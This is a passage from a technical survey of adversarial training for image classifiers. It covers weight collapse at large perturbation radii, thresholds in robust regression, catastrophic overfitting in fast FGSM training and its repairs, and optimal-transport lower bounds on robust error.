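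When Galloway and colleagues increased the radius to 0.5, training became unstable and failed. They attributed this to the model's limited capacity, but under an exact L∞ attack a larger model would have done no better. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with a limit of 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell a 3 from a 7. We therefore can't tell from the result at 0.5 whether adversarial training is weak or the task is impossible. Testing radii between 0.25 and 0.5 would have been more informative, because a linear model must collapse once the attacker can make the two class averages identical, even if individual digits remain distinguishable.

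### Changing a few pixels

The more serious problem with the model trained at 0.25 was that training had concentrated its weights on a small number of pixels. Galloway and colleagues picked out the pixels with the largest and smallest weights and set them to 1, the brightest value. With about 20 of the image's 784 pixels changed, the FGSM-trained model did no better than chance. An undefended model withstood this attack but failed against FGSM, and the weight-decay model held up reasonably well against both.

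Training concentrates the weights because an L∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of their absolute values. Training therefore reduces that sum, and relying on a few strong pixels is an efficient way to do so. This can make the model more vulnerable to an attacker who may change only five pixels, but by the full range, since that attacker can shift the score by the sum of the five largest absolute weights. Suppose one model puts a weight of 1 on each of 100 pixels and another puts a weight of 3 on each of 10. An L∞ attack of size 0.25 shifts the first model's score by 25 and the second's by 7.5, but changing five pixels can shift the first model's score by 5 and the second's by 15.

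Two details weaken this as evidence against adversarial training in particular. First, strong L1 weight decay also concentrates the weights, and Galloway and colleagues took some of the pixels for their attack from a model trained that way. A model with very strong L1 decay misclassified only 25% of images under FGSM, slightly fewer than the FGSM-trained model, but they suspected that this model was also fragile in other ways. Both methods penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which causes the weakness. Second, the comparison seems to favor the undefended model, since the attack targeted pixels that were important in other models. An attack designed for the undefended model's own weights might have done more damage.

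Galloway and colleagues also tested deep networks on CIFAR-10 with other kinds of attacks, but those results do not follow from the linear argument.

### At what radius do the weights reach zero?

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proved that the collapse also happens with more than two classes, using a linear classifier with *K* classes and no bias. For some directions of the weights, the loss is lowest when the weights are scaled down to zero. Theorem 1 shows that the set of these directions never shrinks as the radius increases, and that beyond some radius it contains every direction. Zero weights are then optimal, and the model is a constant classifier, which gives the same answer to every input. Its loss is log *K*, or 2.303 for ten classes.

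The threshold in their proof depends on the weights, but a simpler argument gives a fixed one. If the radius is at least as large as the input, measured in the same norm, the attacker can move the input to the origin. Every class has a score of zero there, whatever the weights are, so the worst-case loss is at least log *K*. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, an L∞ radius of 1 is always enough. The collapse usually happens at a smaller radius, because the attacker only has to merge the class averages.

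Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single example at *x* = 1 and a model with one weight. With a radius of 0.6, a weight of size 2 with the correct sign has a loss of 0.371, below the 0.693 of a zero weight. With a radius of 1.2, its loss is 0.913, and a zero weight gives the lowest loss. The loss curve also has a kink at zero that gets sharper as the radius grows.

### Two thresholds in linear regression

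Ribeiro and colleagues found exact thresholds for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Here the attacker tries to make the squared error as large as possible. For a linear model with weights β, the training loss over *n* examples becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i - x_i^\top\beta| + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

where ‖β‖\* is the L1 norm of the weights for L∞ attacks and the L2 norm for L2 attacks.

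Their first threshold applies when the model has more weights than training examples and the examples are linearly independent. Many choices of weights then fit the training data exactly. At every radius from just above zero up to the threshold, adversarial training selects the same one of these, the choice with the smallest norm. Above the threshold, the model stops fitting the data exactly.

The second threshold is the radius at which zero weights become optimal. It exists even when the model doesn't have more weights than examples. It equals ‖*X*ᵀ*y*‖ / ‖*y*‖₁, where *X* holds the training inputs, *y* holds their target values, and the numerator uses the same norm that measures the attacker's perturbations. If the targets are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, this is half the distance between the class averages, the same radius as in logistic regression.

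The weights can change abruptly at these thresholds. Take a single training example of length 1 with a target of 1, and let *a* be the weight along its direction. Between *a* = 0 and *a* = 1, the worst-case error is 1 − (1 − ε)*a*. This is smallest at *a* = 1, an exact fit, when ε is below 1, and at *a* = 0 when ε is above 1, so the best weight jumps from 1 to 0 as the radius passes 1. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the weights, instead shrinks the best weight gradually, to 1/(1 + λ), as λ grows.

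*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) reports the same contrast in models that predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Under L2 adversarial training, all ten weights dropped to zero together at a radius of about 0.32, whereas under ridge regression they shrank slowly. L∞ training set the weights to zero one after another, much as the lasso does, a standard method that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. This is consistent with the concentrated weights of the model that classified 3s and 7s.

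The training radius that gave the lowest error on new, attacked data sometimes differed from the attacker's radius. Sridhar and colleagues found the same for deep networks on CIFAR-10.

### Can training teach a preference for wrong answers?

Galloway and colleagues argued that training could do more than make the model collapse. If the shift outweighs the score, they wrote, the model may learn to make wrong predictions, because this would keep the loss in its steep region and allow larger updates that shrink the weights. They called the possible result a *preference* for false predictions, and argued that weight decay does not carry this risk.

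The exact results point to a constant classifier rather than a reversed one. In the worked example, reversing the weights of length 4 puts every clean example on the wrong side of the boundary, at distance 1. An attack of radius 1.5 increases that distance to 2.5, and the loss is 10.0, compared with 2.127 for the original weights and 0.693 for zero weights. Reversing the weights increases the loss at every radius.

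In general, not just in this example, a model whose scores point the wrong way on average can never be the optimum, whatever the radius. The loss is convex, so its average over the training data is at least the loss at the average score. If the average score points the wrong way, the average loss is above 0.693, which is the loss of a model with zero weights. Gradient descent also follows the slope of the loss rather than maximizing the size of its updates.

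Large training steps could carry the weights past zero and make the model wrong for a while. But in the 2018 experiments, the model trained at a radius of 0.25 classified about 96% of clean images correctly, and Galloway and colleagues describe the one trained at 0.5 as fitting noise. Neither result is evidence that training favors wrong answers.

### When every increase in the radius does harm

In the examples so far, adversarial training helped a linear model until the radius became too large. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, constructed a case where it never helps. Each input has *d* values. The first is informative and equals +*r*/2 for one class and −*r*/2 for the other, so *r* is the separation between the classes. The other values are random noise unrelated to the class. The attacker can change only the informative value, and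 by less than *r*/2, so it can't move an example past the midpoint between the classes.

A classifier that uses only the first value withstands every allowed attack, so a perfect solution exists. But the training set has fewer examples than noise values, so the noise alone is enough to separate the training examples perfectly. Weights on the noise help with the training examples but not with new ones.

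Adversarial training pushes the model towards the noise. The attack brings the two classes closer together in the informative value, so this value seems less useful, while the noise values are as useful for fitting the training set as before. Clarysse and colleagues derived the resulting weights exactly, for the classifier with the widest margin around the perturbed examples. Up to a common factor, they are

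$$\big[\; r - 2\varepsilon_{\text{train}},\;\; 2\tilde\gamma\,\tilde\theta \;\big]$$

The first entry is the weight on the informative value. In the second entry, θ̃ is the direction that best separates the training examples using noise alone, and γ̃ is the margin it achieves. Only the first entry depends on the training radius. With a separation of 12, the first entry is 12 after ordinary training and 12 − 9 = 3 after training at a radius of 4.5, so the informative value's weight relative to the noise falls to a quarter of what it was.

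The robust error on new examples is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\sigma\tilde\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It increases with the training radius from the very start, at every test radius below *r*/2. No training radius is useful in this case, not even one that exactly matches the attacker's.

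Clarysse and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations, some using 50 examples of 1,000 values each, a separation of 12 and noise of standard deviation 1. In that setting, γ̃ is typically about 4.5. Against an attack of size 4, the formula gives a robust error of about 0.4% after ordinary training, 9% after training at a radius of 3 and 25% after training at 4.5. When the training set is much smaller relative to the number of values, the difference between the methods shrinks again, because ordinary training also fails to find the informative value.

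### Small image datasets

Clarysse and colleagues then looked for the same effect in neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could place a black 2 × 2-pixel square anywhere in the image. People can still recognize the object, but the square can hide an informative detail. For each test image, they tried every position of the square, so the attack always found a successful position if there was one.

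When trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 had a higher robust error with adversarial training against such masks than with training on clean images. With enough images, adversarial training lowered the robust error instead. Four other networks were also tested, using 500 training images. The table gives error rates in percent, first for ordinary training and then for adversarial training. Susceptibility is the share of images for which some mask changes the model's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

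| Network | Clean error | Robust error | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44 → 52 | 64 → 66 | 50 → 40 |
| ResNet50 | 45 → 53 | 62 → 68 | 47 → 45 |
| VGG11 | 40 → 48 | 55 → 63 | 43 → 34 |
| VGG16 | 41 → 50 | 60 → 65 | 48 → 42 |

Adversarial training did make all four networks' answers more stable under attack, but it also made them wrong more often on clean images, and robust error counts a stable wrong answer as an error. The increase in robust error was only two points for ResNet34, and the table gives no margins of error, so the consistency across networks is stronger evidence than any single figure. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training raised ResNet18's robust error further.

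A similar pattern appeared in photographs of water birds and land birds, where the attacker could darken or brighten the bird but not the background. With 20 training images and early stopping, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. With a few hundred images, adversarial training was better. When the attacker could blur the bird as if it were moving, adversarial training hurt with 20 images but already helped with 50.

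### Which results depend on the model, the data or the attack?

The collapse to zero weights occurs with any amount of data and under attacks in any of the usual norms, but the proofs assume a linear model. Liu and colleagues point out that their theorem does not hold for deep networks, whose loss is not convex, although they saw deep networks become constant classifiers in some cases. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that a linear model cannot be constant around each training example and still give different answers to different examples, whereas a sufficiently large network can. Such a network may therefore resist perturbations that would reduce a linear model to guessing. The choice of model stops mattering only when the attacker can make the classes identical, as with the grey digits.

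Clarysse and colleagues' theorem depends much more on the data. It requires fewer training examples than noise values. A linear classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10's training set would not meet this condition, because the set has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each. Deep networks have enough weights to memorize far larger training sets, so we can't use the same comparison to determine when they are safe. The experiments suggest that the number of images needed for adversarial training to help varies widely with the task, from under 50 for blurred birds to more than 500 for masks on CIFAR-10.

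The harm also depends on the type of attack. The theorem covers attacks that change only the informative value. It extends to small L1 attacks, because the most damaging L1 attack on a linear model changes only the value with the largest weight. It does not cover L∞ or L2 attacks, which may spread most of their change over the noise. Weights on the noise also increase the loss under an L∞ attack, so training against that attack discourages the weights that cause the harm here. This is consistent with the benefit of L∞ training in the CIFAR-10 sweeps and in the experiment with 3s and 7s.

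## Why do deep networks become hard to train at large radii?

Deep networks often fail at large radii too, although the proof that a large radius turns a linear model into a constant classifier does not cover them. Either no setting of the weights makes the network robust to such large perturbations, or such weights exist and training doesn't find them. If a different training procedure finds robust weights for the same network at the same radius, the original procedure caused the failure.

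### When the worst-case input jumps

Liu and colleagues, who proved the result for linear models, also studied how a larger radius affects gradient descent in deep networks. Each training step computes the weight gradient at the worst perturbation for the current weights. A slight change in the weights usually changes that perturbation slightly, but sometimes a quite different perturbation becomes the worst one, and the gradient changes abruptly.

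Their one-weight example illustrates this. The input is 1, and the loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), so a negative weight θ is correct. If θ is just above zero, the attacker does the most harm by raising the input to 1 + ε. If θ is just below zero, the attacker lowers it to 1 − ε. As θ increases through zero, the slope of the loss therefore jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2, a difference of ε however small the change in θ. At a radius of 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8.

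For smooth networks in general, Liu and colleagues proved the bound

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

where the constants limit how fast the weight gradient can change with the weights (L_θθ) and with the input (L_θx). The first term goes to zero as the two sets of weights approach each other. The second does not, and it grows in proportion to the radius. This matters because gradient descent relies on the gradient at one point being a fair guide to the gradient a small step away.

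Another theorem limits how often large gradients occur late in training. For example, the probability of a gradient larger than 4εL_θx is below one third. This limit implies that the gradients vanish when the radius is zero, as they should when training settles, but it allows them to stay large when the radius is positive. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

### Gradients at the start and end of training

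Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several radii and tracked the first and last 2,000 weight updates. At the start, gradients were smaller at larger radii. The weights moved away from their random starting point more slowly, and the training error fell more slowly. By the end, gradients were almost zero in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they were larger at larger radii, so the weights were still fluctuating when training stopped.

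The minima were also sharper at larger radii, meaning that the loss rose more steeply around the final weights. To check whether jumping perturbations were involved, Liu and colleagues shifted the weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the attacks. The attacks stayed similar along a random direction but became very different along the most sharply curved one, where the robust error also shot up. This fits the theory well, although sharpness alone is a doubtful sign of a bad solution, since rescaling a network's weights can make a minimum sharper without changing any outputs.

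Training a narrow network can stall completely. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Perturbations cannot change the output of a unit that always outputs zero, so adversarial training favours such "dead" units. If a whole layer dies, no gradient passes back through it, and the later layers receive the same input for every image. The network is then a constant classifier, as in the linear case, but here training can get stuck at this point even though a better solution exists.

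### Training on MNIST at 0.4

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) give the clearest example of training failing to find good weights even though they exist. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with L∞ perturbations. Above a radius of about 0.35, the loss hardly fell even on the training images. Changing the architecture, the optimizer, the learning rate, the random initialization or the attack settings did not help much.

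To remedy this, they trained at 0.3 first, then continued from those weights at 0.4 for five epochs (passes over the data). They also tried raising the radius from zero by 0.01 per epoch. The table gives accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy measured against 200 steps of PGD.

| Training on MNIST | Clean | Test radius 0.3 | Test radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 throughout | 98 | 91 | 15 |
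| 0.3, then 0.4 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| Gradual increase from 0 to 0.4 | 98 | 95 | 91 |

The steep drop just beyond 0.3, which Stutz and colleagues also measured, therefore does not reflect a limit of the digits or the network. Starting from an ordinarily trained model did not work; the initial weights had to be robust already.

To see why, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. When training started from random weights, the curve was roughly bowl-shaped at small radii but not at large ones, so following the slope downhill may not lead to the solution. When training started from the weights trained at 0.3, the curve was close to bowl-shaped even at the larger radius. The loss along a single line through a space of many thousands of dimensions is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the slow starts on CIFAR-10.

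At a radius of 0.5, the uniform-grey attack limits any classifier to about 11% accuracy, the share of the most common digit. A model trained at this radius with the same trick still scored 80% against PGD with the step size used in training. Taking more, smaller steps reduced this to 30%, and using the gradient itself rather than its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. These stronger attacks did not significantly lower the accuracy of the model trained at 0.4, so that result seems much more reliable.

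On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller. A ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 and then at 16/255 reached 32% accuracy against attacks of 16/255, compared with 18% for a model trained only at 8/255, while clean accuracy fell from 87% to 75%. Training at 8/255 and then at 32/255 gave 16% accuracy against attacks of 32/255, not far above the 10% that a constant classifier gets, and clean accuracy fell to 33%. Schedules that gradually increased the perturbation size from zero failed in these experiments.

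### Raising the radius during training

Starting with a small radius lets the weights leave their initial region while gradients are still large. By the time the radius reaches its target, the network has learned useful features. Liu and colleagues raised the radius from zero to the target, either linearly or along a cosine curve, and then held it there. In their periodic version for CIFAR-10, they reset both the radius and the learning rate after 100 and 150 of 200 epochs, saved the model at the end of each period, and combined the three models' predictions.

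The table compares a constant radius with the straight-line schedule. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks tested, and all values are percentages.

| Network and target radius | Clean, constant | Clean, rising | Robust, constant | Robust, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST, 0.4 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 83.0 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 |
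| VGG, three models | 71.7 | 78.1 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 42.7 | 44.3 |
| ResNet18, three models | 79.0 | 79.7 | 49.0 | 49.3 |

The schedule improves robust accuracy only slightly. For ResNet18, resetting the learning rate and combining three models helps more, adding about six points even at a constant radius. On CIFAR-10, the schedule's clearest benefit is higher clean accuracy for VGG.

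The LeNet row also shows that training with a constant radius of 0.4 can work on MNIST, so whether it succeeds may depend on the network and the settings. The constant radius worked for a narrower range of learning rates than the schedules did, and warming up the learning rate instead of the radius did not bring similar benefits.

A schedule helps much more when training starts from a network already trained on clean images. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, adapted such networks to new tasks. With a fixed radius of 4/255, accuracy on held-out images stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on a dataset of varied objects, epoch 25 on car models and past epoch 30 on aircraft types. The final model was worse when this delay was longer. Their schedule starts with clean images and steadily raises the radius to the target.

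For Swin, a vision transformer, trained on car models at 8/255, replacing the fixed radius with the schedule raised clean accuracy from 13.2% to 78.0% and robust accuracy from 5.6% to 23.5%. On dog breeds, where the fixed radius had worked tolerably, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 46.1% to 60.5% but lowered robust accuracy from 11.1% to 8.7%. A smaller training radius would produce the same pattern as the dog-breed result, as expected, since the schedule spends part of its time at smaller radii. Ngnawé and colleagues also cite earlier studies of training from scratch in which gradually increasing the radius did little for ResNets but improved vision transformers.

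### Catastrophic overfitting

Some training failures are sudden. Training with many-step attacks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have often tried one-step FGSM attacks instead. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way at a radius of 8/255. It classified 85% of clean images correctly, but none under a 50-step PGD attack. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

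In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), FGSM and PGD were almost equally effective against a network trained with FGSM for about 23 epochs. Then, within one epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM had stopped finding harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on easy images.

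FGSM always moves the same distance, so the training loss depends only on the network's answers at the end of that one step. After the collapse, the network answers correctly at that point but incorrectly at others within the allowed region. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) reported that their collapsed network had 38% accuracy against FGSM at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255. Against PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at all three sizes. They call this narrow resistance "epsilon overfitting".

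The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single layer of four filters, trained at a radius of 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. When they set that filter to zero, the loss gradient again pointed in similar directions across the allowed region. They could not find particular filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

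Other papers describe the change at different levels. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the collapsed network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training perturbation to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that controls a model's answer. These two accounts are compatible with each other and with the geometric explanation.

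Catastrophic overfitting is hard to detect from the training loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracked a ResNet18 in steps of 100 batches and kept a running average of its weights. During the 100 batches in which the network collapsed, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but PGD accuracy fell by about 70% in relative terms. Because the loss changes so little along this line, gradient descent does little to move the weights back.

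### Why larger radii trigger the collapse

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, and the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the radius. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared did almost equally well up to a radius of 6/255. Beyond that, the one-step methods began to collapse, and training with two steps of PGD collapsed at a larger radius.

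Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point in the allowed region. With a step of 10/255, this raised accuracy against PGD at 8/255 from zero to 46%. They attributed the gain to the greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by restricting many-step PGD to the corners of the region, where FGSM lands. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD, so variety was not essential.

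They argued that the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation smaller. For a step of 10/255, the typical change per value is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well (45.4% compared with 45.6%, both with early stopping). The random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again.

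These thresholds are specific to CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs but the plain version didn't, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs enough times to explain this result.

### Detecting and preventing it

The simplest check is to run PGD periodically on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy on them drops. Wong and colleagues got a model with 38.9% robust accuracy this way, but its clean accuracy was only 71% because training had ended early. PGD also needs enough steps for this check. In the 2026 weight-drift experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the model.

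An earlier sign is that the direction of the training attack begins to diverge from that of PGD, which happened 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. For another, Teymourian and colleagues compare the loss gradients at the starting image and the attacked image, both of which training already computes. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

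Several repairs follow from these diagnoses:

- GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalizes differences between gradients within the allowed region. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255 but made training about three times slower than FGSM. It also adds a term to the training objective.
- N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds stronger random noise and doesn't clip the result back to the allowed region. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, likewise found that adding noise to the image is enough at large perturbation sizes.
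- The weight-drift paper resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Its base method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs, and with resets in none of four. Timing is critical: in one run, a threshold of ten points fired an epoch later, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Resets can't save plain FGSM training, whose average drifts too.
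- SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates how curved the loss is from the previous batch and shortens the attack step where the curvature is high. It also draws a separate random step for every value in the image.

Teymourian and colleagues trained four fast methods on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 16/255. ATAS, like SORA, adapts its step size, and MultiGrad requires more computation. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD at the training radius, both in percent.

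| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

At 4/255, all four methods are within about five points of one another. At 16/255, MultiGrad has no robust accuracy left and ATAS has little, while N-FGSM and SORA keep 29% and 27%. MultiGrad's failure between 12/255 and 16/255 therefore doesn't mean that adversarial training in general stops working there. ATAS's results at the two largest radii varied widely between runs, which would be expected if some runs collapsed and others did not.

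A method that avoids the collapse on CIFAR-10 may still collapse on other datasets. On PathMNIST, a dataset of colorectal tissue images, N-FGSM had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while SORA had 35.5%. With a shorter step, N-FGSM could reach 37% on PathMNIST against ten-step PGD, but the same setting lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49% to 40%.

### Which failures can a better procedure repair?

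The training procedure clearly caused two of the failures. The MNIST network that learned nothing at radius 0.4 did well with the same loss and radius when it started from weights trained at 0.3. Catastrophic overfitting occurs when the training attack fails to carry out the inner maximization, and many-step PGD or a better one-step attack avoids it without changing the objective. The training procedure also caused the near-failures in fine-tuning, since only the schedule differed.

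The abrupt gradient changes are harder to classify. They come from the maximization in the objective, so no schedule removes them, but a good starting point makes them less damaging.

Even when these repairs prevent a collapse, N-FGSM's robust accuracy falls from 66% at 4/255 to 29% at 16/255. Many-step training doesn't do much better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 30.7% for ten-step PGD training at 16/255, though they tested it with a stronger attack. Better optimization might recover some of the lost accuracy, but part of the loss may be unavoidable if perturbations of that size start to change what the image shows.

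One failed run is therefore weak evidence for Galloway and colleagues' claim about large training perturbations. To show that a radius is too large for adversarial training itself, an experimenter would also have to show that training still fails when the radius is increased gradually and when the attack uses many steps.

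## When is a perturbation large enough to change the right answer?

Adversarial training keeps the original label on every perturbed image. If the perturbation changes what the image shows, that label is wrong, and a better optimizer makes the model learn it more reliably. Gradual schedules and stronger attacks can't fix this, because the wrong labels are part of the training objective. How much this matters depends on how large a perturbation must be to change the right answer.

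### A forced error with two points

In a minimal example from Stutz and colleagues, every input is one of two numbers that are ε apart, one in class A and the other in class B. An ordinary classifier makes no errors on these inputs. But if the training radius is also ε, the attacker can change either number into the other.

Suppose 30% of the examples belong to A, and let *q* be the probability that the model gives to A. The attacker always picks whichever point is worse for the true class, so the model gains nothing by answering differently at the two points. Its average loss is then

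$$-0.3\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.3, where it equals 0.611. The trained model therefore answers B everywhere and gets 30% of the clean examples wrong. In general, the forced error rate equals the rarer class's share of the examples. Training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples gives the same error, but a method that requires less confidence on larger perturbations can avoid it.

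At a radius between half the gap and the whole gap, the attacker can still move both points to the same place in the middle, so no model can resist every attack on both. But a flexible model can classify both clean points correctly without increasing its training loss, because the attacker can't move either point to the other's original position. Overlap forces clean errors only when the radius reaches the whole gap. At radii below half the gap, a model can be accurate and fully robust.

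### How far apart are real images?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these gaps in four datasets. For each training image, they found the L∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset and the radius they took as typical. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of the ImageNet classes.

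| Dataset | Typical radius | Smallest gap | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54/255 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 24/255 | 12/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | about 1/255 | 46/255 | 23/255 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and a few duplicates with conflicting labels. Test images were slightly further from training images of other classes than training images of different classes were from one another.

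The typical radius should be compared with half the gap, whereas Yang and colleagues compare it with the whole gap, which they describe as several times larger. Half the gap is 3.4 times the typical radius on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 times on SVHN. On MNIST, half the gap is above the customary limit of 0.3 but below 0.4.

Yang and colleagues also proved that if all classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every perturbation up to *r*. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. A perturbation of size *r* leaves the input at most *r* from its own class and at least *r* from every other. They concluded that robustness and accuracy are compatible in principle and that the tradeoff seen in practice comes from training methods. The robust models they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches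 off parts of a network during training, narrowed this difference.

### Lower bounds from optimal transport

The smallest gap shows when the first two images come into conflict, meaning that the attacker can turn both into the same picture. It doesn't show how many errors follow. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked this out for two classes. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, matching two images costs nothing if they lie within twice the radius of each other and costs 1 otherwise. If *C* is the lowest average cost of matching one class to the other, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve is

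$$\frac{1-C}{2}$$

Suppose we have 100 images of each class and can form at most 40 conflicting pairs without using an image twice. Every classifier must fail on at least one image in each pair, so it makes at least 40 errors on 200 images, or 20%. The formula gives the same result, since *C* is 0.6.

For two CIFAR-10 classes under L∞ attacks, the lower bound on error is zero up to a radius of about 0.2, or 51/255. Yang and colleagues found a conflict at a much smaller radius, 27/255, by searching all ten classes for the single closest pair of images. One conflicting pair adds almost nothing to the error, so the bound can stay near zero well beyond that radius. For 3s and 7s in MNIST, the bound stays at or near zero until the radius reaches 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image the same grey and the bound is 50%.

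Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the calculation to more than two classes, where checking pairs of images is no longer enough. For example, if an attacker can make any two of three images from different classes identical, but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two possible classes is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, guessing is right only a third of the time. Dai and colleagues therefore list every group of images that the attacker can make identical and solve a linear program to find the lowest possible error.

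On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the bound under L2 attacks is still zero at a radius of 2.0, four times the usual limit. By a radius of 3, about three million groups of three images are in conflict, so the bound must become positive between 2 and 3. Actual models do far worse than the bound. The best certified CIFAR-10 models in 2023, whose robustness is mathematically proven, had error rates of 60% at a radius of 1.0 and 80% at 2.0.

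These figures also cast doubt on an explanation in the 2019 paper. Bhagoji and colleagues found that adversarial training on two CIFAR-10 classes stopped converging beyond an L2 radius of 1.5, and suspected the cause was that much of the perturbed data lay close to the boundary between the classes. But if no images conflict at 2.0, overlap can't be what stopped training at 1.5. Dai and colleagues saw a similar failure with three classes. At a radius where the bound was close to zero, TRADES could not get the error much below 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, and larger networks helped only a little.

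García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, proposed using lower bounds on adversarial error to choose the training radius without training many models. They regard a forced error of 20% as a sign that the radius is too large. The bounds can rule out extreme radii, but they can't help choose between 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, because they are zero at both.

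*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives bounds for cross-entropy, the loss that most training uses. These bounds are tighter than those obtained by counting errors. In the example with two points, counting errors gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the training loss, but the true minimum is 0.611. Changing the loss doesn't change the radius at which the images begin to conflict.

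### Why the gaps don't settle the matter

All these calculations can be misleading because they use only the images in a dataset and leave out images that could exist between them. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives the exact lowest error for a simple case, in which two equally common classes follow bell curves of the same width. If their centres are four standard deviations apart, the lowest possible error is 2.3% without an attack, 16% if the attacker can move inputs by one standard deviation, and 50% at two standard deviations, where a classifier that always gives the same answer does as well as any other.

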